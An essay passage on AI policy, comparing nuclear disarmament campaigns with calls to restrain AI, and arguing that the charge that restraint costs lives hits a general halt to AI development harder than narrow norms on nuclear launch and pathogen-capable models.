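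Campaigners against nuclear weapons seldom had to answer a charge like Andreessen's, that restraint lets people die. Defenders of the bombing of Hiroshima said it had saved lives, and most Americans believed them, but after 1945 any such claim was about a war that might never happen. AI companies can point to a new medical use every few months, so a general halt to AI development is much harder to defend morally than a ban on one weapon. The charge is much weaker against a narrower norm, because no patient would die if governments kept AI from launching nuclear weapons, and few would if companies refused to publish models that help novices make a pathogen.
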